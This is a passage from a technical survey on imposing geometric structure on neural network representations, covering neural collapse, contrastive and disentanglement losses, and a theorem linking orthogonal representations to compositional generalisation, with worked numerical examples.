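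Other work measures how many neurons matter at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

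That model may be unusually sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5%. The largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron is legible, a person may have to read a great many of them to explain one prediction.

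Interpretable neurons would not eliminate superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, and each neuron writes an output vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. These 458,752 vectors cannot all be orthogonal. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition in both would cause too much interference. On this view, training leaves superposition in the residual stream, where most probes, steering vectors and geometric losses operate.

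If the case for neurons holds, ordinary training already supplies many readable axes, so imposed structure has to offer something more. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as ready-made tools in open-weight models. The neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A designer who imposes a geometry can still choose which concepts have an axis and where it lies, and can try to gather into one place a concept that would otherwise be spread over many neurons. This may not make the model generalise better, because a model with legible neurons can still fail on new combinations of concepts.

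## Training classes into tight, evenly spaced clusters

The training images for an image classifier already have class labels. A simple way to impose a geometry is to use those labels to group the representations of all the dog images in one place and all the cat images in another, with a wide gap between them. Ordinary training often produces a similar arrangement, so the question is what a designer gains by requiring it.

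### Pulling classes together and pushing them apart

Centre loss, which Yandong Wen and colleagues introduced for face recognition in 2016, keeps a centre c for each class. It penalises the distance between each image's representation hᵢ and the centre of its own class yᵢ:

L_centre = ½ Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − c_yᵢ‖²

This loss would be zero if every image, whatever its class, were mapped to the same point, so designers combine it with an ordinary classification loss that keeps the classes apart.

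Triplet loss both pulls and pushes. It compares an anchor image a with a positive p, which is another image of the same class, and a negative n from a different class:

L_triplet = max(0, ‖a − p‖² − ‖a − n‖² + m)

Here m is a margin, as in TransE. Many triplets soon satisfy it and no longer contribute to the loss, so good results usually depend on finding difficult ones.

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use many positives and negatives at once. They scale every vector z to length one and compute, for each anchor i,

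Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_p log [exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ)]

P(i) is the set of other images in the batch with the anchor's label, and p runs over this set. In the denominator, a runs over all images in the batch except the anchor. The temperature τ, which they set to 0.1, controls how much the most similar images dominate the sum.

Suppose the anchor is a cat. The batch also contains two other cats, whose dot products with the anchor are 0.9 and 0.5, and a dog at 0.7. Dividing by 0.1 and taking exponentials gives about 8,103 and 148 for the cats and 1,097 for the dog. The cats' shares of the total are 0.867 and 0.016, so the loss is ½(0.14 + 4.14) = 2.14. Almost all of it comes from the second cat, which is less similar to the anchor than the dog is. If training raises that cat's dot product to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.76. The loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69, because the two cats'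 shares cannot add up to more than 1.

Khosla and colleagues apply this loss to z, which a small extra network, the projector, computes from the encoder's output. After training, they discard the projector, keep the encoder's output as the representation, and fit a linear classifier to it. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 network trained this way reached 78.7% accuracy. The published result for cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, was 78.2% with the same kind of image distortions in training. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, the figures were 76.5% and 75.3%. The contrastive networks were also slightly more robust to noise and blur.

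### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that clusters form under cross-entropy even though it has no term for them. They trained three types of image network on seven datasets, and kept training them long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly.

In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class's images converged on their class average. Once the average over all images was subtracted, the class averages became equal in length, with the same angle between every pair. The classifier's weight vector for each class also came to point in the same direction as that class's average, so the network in effect chose the class with the nearest average.

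This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. Its angles follow from a short calculation. Let v₁ to v_K be the centred class averages, scaled to length one. They sum to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c, so

0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c, and therefore c = −1/(K − 1)

No arrangement of K unit vectors can give every pair a cosine below −1/(K − 1), because the squared length of their sum would then be negative. At this limit, three class vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

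Papyan and colleagues report that test accuracy improved while the networks collapsed. The median gain was 0.35 percentage points, measured from the first pass through the training data with practically no errors to the end of training. Accuracy fell in three of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, including two of the three on ImageNet, where a DenseNet went from 65.0% to 62.4%. The experiment does not separate collapse from other effects of longer training, so it doesn't show that the geometry caused the gains.

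### Fixing the simplex in advance

If training tends towards a simplex, a designer can build one into the final layer from the start. In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) set the classifier's weight vectors to the corners of a randomly rotated simplex and never update them. The rest of the network learns to map each image to the corner assigned to its class.

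On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have equal numbers of images, the fixed classifier scored 92.6% and the learned one 93.1%. The fixed simplex therefore did not improve accuracy in a setting where ordinary training can find the arrangement by itself.

Imbalanced data are a better test, because training can fail to separate rare classes. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images contains ten otters and ten badgers. The gradient pulls the otter weight vector towards ten images and pushes it away from the other 9,990. The badger vector gets almost the same push, so the two can end up pointing the same way. Fixing the weight vectors in a simplex prevents this by keeping them evenly spaced. Yang, Chen and colleagues prove that this leads to full collapse whatever the class sizes, in a simplified model where the optimiser can place every image's last-layer vector freely.

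Real networks followed the theory only up to a point. When the rarest class in CIFAR-10 had 1/50 as many images as the commonest, fixing the simplex raised accuracy from 77.6% to 79.5%. At 1/200, it lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 60.4%. The team then replaced cross-entropy with a loss that only pulls. For vectors of length one, it is

L = ½(w·h − 1)²

where w is the fixed vector of the correct class. With this loss, the fixed simplex beat a learned classifier with cross-entropy by an average of 2.0 points for ResNet and 1.1 for DenseNet across four imbalanced datasets, although some settings got slightly worse. The method also gives rare classes more weight, which could help by itself, but it generally outperformed a weighted version of cross-entropy too.

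Some of the benefit of the fixed simplex is faster training. On an imbalanced version of ImageNet, it led by 41.8% to 34.6% after 90 epochs, but by only 44.7% to 44.3% in networks trained for 180 epochs.

### What collapsed classes lose

Complete collapse erases information. If every photo of a dog has the same representation, no later classifier can use it to distinguish a poodle from a beagle. Equal spacing also removes similarities between classes, because a dog is then as far from a wolf as from a lorry.

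Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured the effect on new tasks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to the last hidden layer for eight other datasets. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the networks, letting all the weights change on the new task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the losses. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, and cosine softmax compares an image with each class by angle alone.

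| Training loss | ImageNet | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Average of eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 86.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 85.6 |

Every loss that improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the ImageNet classes more widely, and the frozen representations usually transferred worse. On a dataset of pet breeds, however, label smoothing did slightly better than cross-entropy. ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds, so separating its classes may preserve information useful for that task.

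Fine-tuning removed most of the differences. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss mainly affected the last third of the network, so the earlier layers still held the features needed for the new tasks. This probably explains why Khosla and colleagues, who also fine-tuned their networks, found that supervised contrastive training transferred about as well as cross-entropy (84.3% against 84.7%, averaged over 12 datasets).

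### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Tight clusters help a system recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes. If familiar images occupy small regions, an unfamiliar one is more likely to land outside them. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed a layer was, the better it detected unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77) and the worse it transferred to new classes (−0.60).

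They therefore put the two jobs in different layers. A loss on the encoder's output pushes each representation away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which keeps images of the same class from merging. The projector after the encoder has two layers with frozen simplex weights and encourages collapse. To detect unfamiliar images, they compute a score from the network's outputs and set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images are accepted. The detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted.

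In VGG17, the encoder had a transfer error of 41.9% and a detection error of 87.6%, while the projector had 66.4% and 65.1%. A standard VGG17 had 49.5% and 94.9%, so using the encoder for transfer and the projector for detection reduced both errors, though the projector still accepted nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar images. Error on the original classes was slightly higher, at 12.6% instead of 12.2%.

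The most direct evidence for the imposed simplex comes from comparing the frozen projector with a trainable one in an otherwise identical setup. Freezing the projector lowered the detection error from 74.0% to 65.1%. The transfer result is harder to attribute to a geometric loss because Harun and colleagues also replaced the encoder's batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole batch, with a method that treats each image separately. Without that replacement, the transfer error was 52.0%, higher than in the standard network. The replacement reduced collapse, but it may also have helped in other ways.

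### When a circle is better than a simplex

A simplex places all classes equally far apart, which is the wrong arrangement if the classes are related. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) analyses networks that learn addition modulo 97, where counting returns to 0 after 96, so 90 + 10 = 3. Each possible answer is a class, and neural collapse would predict a simplex in 96 dimensions. The networks instead arrange both the input numbers and the answers on circles in two dimensions.

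Tan and colleagues first compare the cross-entropy and weight-decay penalty of two arrangements of the classes, a circle and a simplex. With vectors of length one and a temperature of 1, cross-entropy is about 0.24 higher for the circle, and this gap hardly grows with the number of classes. The weight-decay penalty, however, is smaller for the circle. If the classifier's matrix is the product of two layers, weight decay in effect penalises the sum of that matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction. The circle has two singular values of 6.96, for a sum of 13.9, while the simplex has 96 of about 1.005, for a sum of 96.5.

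The circle therefore has the lower total loss when the strength of weight decay exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.003. At a strength of 0.01, weight decay adds 0.14 to the loss of the circle and 0.97 to that of the simplex. This difference of 0.83 is much larger than the 0.24 by which the simplex has lower cross-entropy.

This comparison uses only the number of classes, so it would also apply to 97 species of animal. Addition differs from classifying animal photos because the network can use a circle to compute the answer. Two vectors of equal length at angles θ_a and θ_b can add up to a vector at the angle halfway between them, (θ_a + θ_b)/2. If the network places each input a at the angle 4πa/97, the sum for a and b can point to 2π(a + b)/97, where the correct answer lies.

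But for about half of all pairs, the sum points in exactly the opposite direction, so a real network also needs a nonlinear step. The proof avoids this complication by assumption, starts from a classifier that is already two-dimensional, and requires a prime modulus and equally common classes. The study is mostly theoretical and does not measure how much a fixed simplex would harm a network on this task.

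### Spreading representations evenly

Some training methods spread representations out without using class labels. In 2020, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola described contrastive learning in terms of two quantities, for vectors of length one:

alignment = average of ‖x − x⁺‖²
uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2‖x − y‖²)

Here x and x⁺ come from two altered versions of the same image, such as different crops, and x and y come from two random images. Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. The alignment term would be lowest if all images were at one point, and the uniformity term prevents this by spreading them over the sphere.

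In 2025, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun proposed LeJEPA, which trains a model's representation vectors towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this distribution minimises the expected error on later tasks that are unknown during training. Their loss projects the vectors onto random directions and penalises departures from a bell curve. GeoLAN's penalty for language models also uses random directions but measures only the variance along them.

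An even spread does not guarantee that a representation records which attribute belongs to which object. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, February 2026) tested this ability, called binding, in 26 pretrained image encoders. For example, the query might show a red circle to the left of a green square. The correct match has the same shapes in the same positions but in other colours, while a wrong option might have the square on the left. An encoder's answer is the option whose representation has the highest cosine similarity to the query, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

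Measures of even spread hardly predicted the binding scores. Isotropy, the share of the variance outside the single largest direction, had a correlation of 0.11 with binding. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the representations effectively use, had a correlation of 0.10. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The isotropy result should be read with caution because 23 of the 26 encoders scored between 0.89 and 0.94, which leaves little variation that could correlate with binding, although the participation ratio varied more.

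A better predictor was how the encoder responds to small changes in an image. Chung and Kim take the Jacobian of the encoder's output with respect to the pixels, find its singular values σᵢ, and compute

effective rank = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

Four equal singular values give a rank of 4, and one much larger than the rest gives a rank near 1. The average rank over many images had a correlation of 0.69 with binding. Among 13 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the average rank also had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on a test that uses natural photos.

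Chung and Kim call CLIP's 13% "near-chance", but guessing would score 25%, and 21 of the 26 encoders scored below that. Their similarity scores must have been systematically higher for wrong options. A low score therefore does not prove that the information is missing, since a trained probe might still recover it.

Losses on global statistics may still be useful. The study's two best encoders, Barlow Twins (44.6%) and VICReg (43.6%), were trained with losses that penalise correlations between the dimensions of the representation. Chung and Kim argue that such losses also keep the encoder sensitive to many different changes in the image, because training compares altered versions of each image. But these two and the third-best encoder, SwAV, are the only ones in the test built on ResNet-50, so the architecture may account for some of their lead.

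## Separate factors and new combinations of concepts

Class labels treat "red square" and "red circle" as unrelated categories. To recognise a red circle after seeing only red squares and blue circles, a model needs a representation in which colour and shape vary separately. The most direct design gives each factor its own coordinate, and researchers call the result a disentangled representation.

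### The β-VAE loss

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns from unlabelled images. Its encoder turns an image x into a short list of coordinates, often ten. For each coordinate j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the program draws a random value zⱼ from the normal distribution they define. A second network, the decoder, then rebuilds the image from the list z. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which minimises

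L = −E[log p(x | z)] + β · Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over the random draws. It is low when the decoder gives a high probability to the original image. The second term measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A coordinate adds nothing to this term if it has the standard normal distribution for every image, in which case it carries no information about the image. A coordinate that encodes an image precisely, say with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds about 3.8, and multiplying by β = 8 raises this to about 30.

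An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A larger β makes the model use a coordinate only when it improves the reconstruction substantially. When the penalty is averaged over the dataset, part of it measures how statistically dependent the coordinates are on one another. If size and position vary independently in the images, the model can keep both parts of the penalty low by giving each factor one coordinate. FactorVAE, a later variant, adds a separate penalty on this dependence, weighted by γ.

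*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) stated the hope behind this work, that a model which has learned the factors separately should handle new combinations by recombining familiar values. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported early success with a model that could still reconstruct some combinations, such as thick 7s and narrow 0s, after they were removed from a collection of handwritten digits.

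### Why unlabelled images do not determine the factors

In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can identify the true factors from unlabelled images alone unless it makes further assumptions about the data or the model. Suppose that size z₁ and position z₂ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then a and b are also independent and standard normal. A generator that works from a and b can produce the same images with the same frequencies, even though changing a alters both size and position, so the images support both descriptions equally. The proof covers independent factors with other distributions by stretching each factor until it is normal, rotating the factors the same way, and then undoing the stretching.

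The β-VAE loss does favour some axes over others, because the encoder adds separate noise to each coordinate, but those axes need not match the factors a designer has in mind. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. A designer can get around the proof by supplying labels, or pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. Even the right factors may not be the concepts a task needs. *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) points out that one such concept can depend on several factors.

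### Tests on withheld combinations

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether separate factors help with new combinations. One of their datasets, dSprites, contains white shapes on a black background that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They withheld images in three ways:

- In the easiest test, they divided each factor into three ranges, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and withheld one of them (ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in one corner).
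- In a harder test, they withheld every square in the right half of the image. The model still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- In the hardest test, they withheld every shape in the right half.

They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs with β = 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with three values of γ. All the models reconstructed the withheld images in the easiest test, and all failed the other two. The degree of disentanglement affected only how they failed. Given a square on the right, the less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen there. The results were the same on a second dataset, which showed coloured three-dimensional objects in a room.

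None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so the team also trained a decoder that took the true factor values as input. This decoder had a lower error than the other models but still failed to draw the withheld squares.

Finally, they made recombination part of the task. The model received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. The table gives the disentanglement score, where 1 is perfect, and the reconstruction error (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better).

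| Withheld from training | Disentanglement | Error on training images | Error on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all the factors | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Every image with a certain combination of some factors | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Every image beyond a certain value of one factor | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

Success in the easiest test is weak evidence of recombination, because the training set contains images very similar to the withheld ones. The same doubt applies to the experiment with handwritten digits. Montero and colleagues point out that it did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled model might have done just as well.

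### Where the encoder puts a new combination

A reconstruction could fail even if the encoder places a square on the right at the correct coordinates, because the decoder might be unable to draw it. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) checked this by plotting the coordinates. They used the redrawing task, which produced models with disentanglement scores typically above 0.95.

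The encoder also failed, moving the withheld combinations towards the coordinates of combinations from training. This effect was clearest in dSprites and the coloured objects, and milder in a third dataset, MPI3D.

The team then removed the decoder and trained encoders with labels to output the true factor values. As a geometric loss, this sets a fixed target in which each factor has its own axis, at right angles to the others. These encoders also misplaced the withheld combinations, pulling them towards familiar ones. Prescribing the ideal geometry for every training image therefore does not guarantee it for new combinations.

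Some combinations did transfer. The models correctly placed and reconstructed pairings of floor and wall colour that Montero and colleagues had withheld from training. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a network can read each colour from its own part of the image. But shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so to recognise a square in a new place, the network has to have learned how moving a shape changes an image.

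Architecture can supply some of this knowledge. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes a decoder that copies the coordinate list to every position in the image, along with that position's horizontal and vertical location. After training on circles that never appeared in the middle of the image, the model still placed middle circles almost perfectly in its representation. Montero's team reproduced this result, but the same design failed when they used triangles and squares and left only the squares out of the middle.

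The labelled encoders show why separating the factors was not enough for generalisation to new combinations. Disentanglement scores describe where an encoder puts the combinations it was trained on, but where it puts new ones depends on the function it has learned. Many functions represent left-hand squares and right-hand circles in the same way but differ on right-hand squares, and the training loss does not distinguish between these functions. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) likewise found encoders unreliable on data unlike their training data, regardless of how disentangled their representations were.

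### The premises of a necessity theorem

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assume that a model already handles every new combination of concepts and work out what its representations must look like.

In their theorem, each of k concepts has two values, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. A fixed encoder gives each combination one representation. For each concept, a program trains a linear readout on some of the combinations. The theorem has three premises about these readouts:

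- Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, some region of the representation space makes the readouts output exactly that combination.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted training set classify all 2ᵏ combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem holds under either of two rules for which training sets are allowed. The first allows any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second allows any set consisting of one combination, called the anchor, and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 combinations, and a training set contains 513 of them under the first rule and 11 under the second.

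Divisibility alone limits how many concepts fit in a space. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, so they need a third dimension. In general, k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each has. Superposition can store more concepts than dimensions only because it does not have to support every combination.

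A further premise is that the program trains the readouts by gradient descent on cross-entropy. When the two classes are separable, each readout therefore converges to the widest-margin direction, as in the analysis by Jiang and colleagues. This direction is parallel to the shortest line between the two classes, counting every weighted average of a class's points as part of that class.

### From the premises to right angles

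The proof is easiest to follow with an anchor and its k neighbours. Only one neighbour has the opposite value of concept 1, so it is alone in its class and lies on the margin, where the readout's score is +1 or −1. Every combination is alone in its class for some choice of anchor. Stability requires the same readout for every anchor, so all 2ᵏ combinations score exactly +1 or −1. The score for concept 1 therefore does not depend on the other concepts.

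The shortest line from the lone point ends at a weighted average of the points in the other class. If the lone point and the anchor swap roles, the new lone point's shortest line represents the same displacement in the opposite direction. Suppose the first average gave some weight to a point that differs from the anchor in concept 2. Uselis and colleagues compare the two lines and show that one would then require the same displacement to lower the concept-2 score, while the other would require it not to. This is a contradiction, so the weight must be zero and the line must end at the anchor.

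Changing concept 1 from its first value to its second thus moves the representation by the same vector, 2w₁/‖w₁‖², whatever the other concepts are. Here w₁ is the readout's weight vector. The same holds for every concept, so the representation of a combination c is a sum with one vector per concept value:

h(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

This is linear factorisation. Changing concept 1 leaves the score for concept 2 unchanged, so w₁ and w₂ are at right angles, and so are the two displacements. The paper also proves the converse, that readouts trained on any permitted set transfer and are stable if all 2ᵏ representations have this form.

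### An example with four points

Suppose adding concept 1 moves the representation by u₁ = (1, 0) and adding concept 2 moves it by u₂ = (0.8, 0.6). The four combinations are at 0, u₁, u₂ and u₁ + u₂ = (1.8, 0.6). This is an exact linear factorisation, but the cosine between the two displacements is 0.8. With two concepts, both rules permit training sets of three combinations.

First train the readout for concept 1 on {0, u₁, u₂}. Only u₁ has the concept. The nearest point to it on the line between 0 and u₂ is 0.8·u₂ = (0.64, 0.48), so the readout points along

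(1, 0) − (0.64, 0.48) = (0.36, −0.48)

This direction is at right angles to u₂, so concept 2 does not affect the score. The withheld point u₁ + u₂ gets the same score as u₁, which is correct.

When the training set is instead {0, u₁, u₁ + u₂}, only 0 lacks concept 1, and the nearest point that has it is u₁. The readout points along (1, 0), with its threshold halfway between these two points, at 0.5. The withheld point u₂ scores 0.8, so the readout wrongly detects concept 1 in it.

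If u₂ is (0, 1) instead, both training sets give the direction (1, 0) and the threshold 0.5, and both readouts classify all four points correctly.

### Is stability a reasonable demand?

Requiring identical probabilities forces the right angles, but requiring correct answers on new combinations does not, as a smaller tilt shows. Let u₂ = (0.4, 0.92), which again has a length of about 1. The first training set now gives the direction (0.84, −0.37) and the second gives (1, 0), so the readouts are not stable. Yet for either concept, each of the four possible training sets gives a readout that classifies all four combinations correctly. With displacements of equal length, this works for any angle between 60 and 120 degrees.

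Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They defend it by arguing that, without it, boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the data, and training on a different set can divide the space in a completely different way. They also construct representations that linear readouts classify perfectly but that no sum of concept vectors can describe. These are good reasons to want some stability, but they do not justify requiring exact stability.

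The premise also fits poorly with how gradient descent behaves. When a boundary separates the classes perfectly, the weights keep growing, and the probabilities for correctly classified points approach 0 or 1. In the example with the smaller tilt, the two readouts would eventually give almost identical probabilities for all four points, even though their boundaries differ. The proof avoids this by fixing the scale of the weights and requiring agreement everywhere in the space.

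Whether two directions are at right angles also depends on how the angle is measured. Whitening the four points, as Park and colleagues did with word vectors, makes u₁ and u₂ perpendicular whatever their original angle, unless they are parallel. Someone with unlabelled examples of all the combinations could therefore make the directions perpendicular without changing the encoder, by whitening the representations before training a readout.

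### Partial factorisation in vision models

To test how closely existing models match this geometry, Uselis and colleagues examined three families of image encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The datasets included dSprites, MPI3D and computer-generated pictures of animals. They estimated the vector for "red", for example, by averaging the representations of all red images and subtracting the overall average. They then measured the share of variation explained by sums of such vectors (R²), much as Kutluozen and colleagues did in their reverse test. Before measuring R², they discarded the parts of the representation that the concept readouts do not use and whitened the rest, so that a few large directions could not dominate the score.

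The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect factorisation, so a sum of concept vectors explains about half of the variation that remained after these steps. Every model scored above the random baseline for its dataset, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.42. Displacements for different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Displacements for the same concept had a cosine of about 0.53–0.55, so even a single concept does not move the representation in a constant direction.

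The team then trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on the new combinations. The pattern held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations.

This comparison uses already trained models that also differ in size, data and training method, so a better encoder could score higher on both measures without one causing the other. Both measures also depend on the readouts, which determine which part of the representation counts towards R². Accuracy here means naming each concept separately, which is easier than binding attributes to the right objects.

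### From "necessary" to "worth imposing"

Even if the geometry is necessary, training a model towards it does not guarantee the generalisation. The theorem takes the representations of all combinations as given and is about whether a readout trained on a few will work on the rest. A geometric loss can only arrange the representations of combinations in the training data. The labelled encoders in *Lost in Latent Space* had a target that satisfies the theorem's conclusion exactly, but they still misplaced the squares on the right.

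The converse theorem is more useful to a designer whose encoder has seen nearly every combination but who has labels for only a few. Geometry could then determine whether a simple readout trained on those labels transfers to the other combinations. Even then, a geometric loss would have to improve on ordinary training. When Uselis and colleagues trained networks from scratch on synthetic data with standard classification losses, linear and orthogonal structure emerged without a geometric loss, especially when there were many concepts.

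### Predicting errors from angles

In language models, the angle between two concepts can help predict whether the model will combine them correctly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, attribute many such failures to interference in superposition. For a set S of feature vectors aᵢ involved in a question, they define compositional interference as

CI = maxᵢ (1/|S|) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

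For two vectors, this quantity is half the absolute value of their cosine. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles and rises to 0.5 when they lie along the same line. Computing it requires examples of each concept but no examples of the two combined.

They first trained small transformers on SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions. The models saw between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. In every model whose overall accuracy was between 20% and 99%, ranking commands by interference identified the difficult ones significantly better than a random order. They also checked that neither the length of a command nor how often its words occurred together explained the result.

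They then tested larger models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. They took each step's vector from the last token of that step's question and subtracted the average for similar prompts, because the type of prompt otherwise dominated the angles. When they grouped the questions by interference, accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B fell as interference rose (r = −0.855). OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar patterns.

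A third experiment tested models on facts in different languages. It compared the vector for a fact in English with a subspace estimated from ordinary text in the target language. A larger overlap between the two predicted more errors in every language tested on Llama-3.2-3B. Chinese was an exception in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

The correlation of −0.855 is between group averages, so predictions for individual questions are less reliable. Lu and colleagues also did not change any angles to see whether the errors disappeared. Some other factor may make two steps hard to combine and also make their vectors similar. The study is suggestive evidence for imposing right angles, but it is more immediately useful for choosing which combinations to test or collect data for.

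### Three fingers and the digit 3

Linear factorisation requires a concept to have the same direction in every context. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested this by comparing the step from two to three across contexts as visually different as handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots. It also studied nine other changes, including clean to dirty, young to old and dog to horse, in 46 image encoders.

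Two photographs rarely differ in only one concept, so the team paired images of "two" with images of "three" from the same setting in the way that minimized the total distance between paired representations. They averaged the displacements between pairs to get the concept direction, then measured its cosine with individual displacements, either held out from the same setting or taken from another. They used random pairs of images as the baseline.

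The cosine was significantly above the baseline in 99.1% of tests within a setting, but in only 52.2% of tests between settings. The table gives the share of significant results for five of the changes.

| Change | Within a setting | Between settings |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
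| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Dogs keep their shape in photographs and sketches, and wrinkles appear on both faces and hands, so these concepts look similar in each setting, while three fingers and the digit 3 have no visual similarity of this kind.

For the change from two to three, a network trained on image labels had cosines of 0.45–0.59 within each setting, but eight of the 12 comparisons between settings were no better than the baseline. In a CLIP model, all 12 were significant, but the similarity was still weak, with cosines of only 0.08–0.29 between settings compared with 0.51–0.74 within them. Captions may help, because the word "three" can accompany both kinds of image.

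For all ten changes, encoders with more consistent directions within settings also tended to have more consistent directions between settings. Sonthalia and colleagues then estimated the midpoint between the two classes from five labelled images of each, and used the direction from one setting to classify images from another. For the three changes they plotted, this method worked better in encoders whose directions agreed more between settings.

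In the solvable network of Yang, Saxe and Latham, this kind of agreement depended on the structure of the inputs and the required outputs. A designer who places "three" on an axis using only handwritten digits has no reason to expect raised fingers to lie along the same axis. The designer would also need to include fingers, spheres and dots in the geometric loss.

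## Straight paths through a language model's hidden states

Semantic Tube Prediction (STP), a training method from February 2026, rewards straight paths through a language model's hidden states. Each path consists of the last-layer representations of a text's tokens, taken in order. LeJEPA instead aims for an even spread of points, regardless of their order. Neither method needs examples of a named concept such as "three", because STP's loss, like LeJEPA's, is defined without reference to particular concepts. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) report in *Semantic Tube Prediction* that STP matched ordinary fine-tuning with one-sixteenth of the training data.

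The method rests on what Huang and colleagues call the geodesic hypothesis, the idea that text traces geodesics on a smooth surface of meanings. A geodesic is the straightest route on a curved surface, such as a great circle on a globe. If the hypothesis is right, the model's representations, apart from errors, should follow paths that are almost straight over short stretches. The method treats movement along the path as signal and movement away from it as noise.

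### An angle between three tokens

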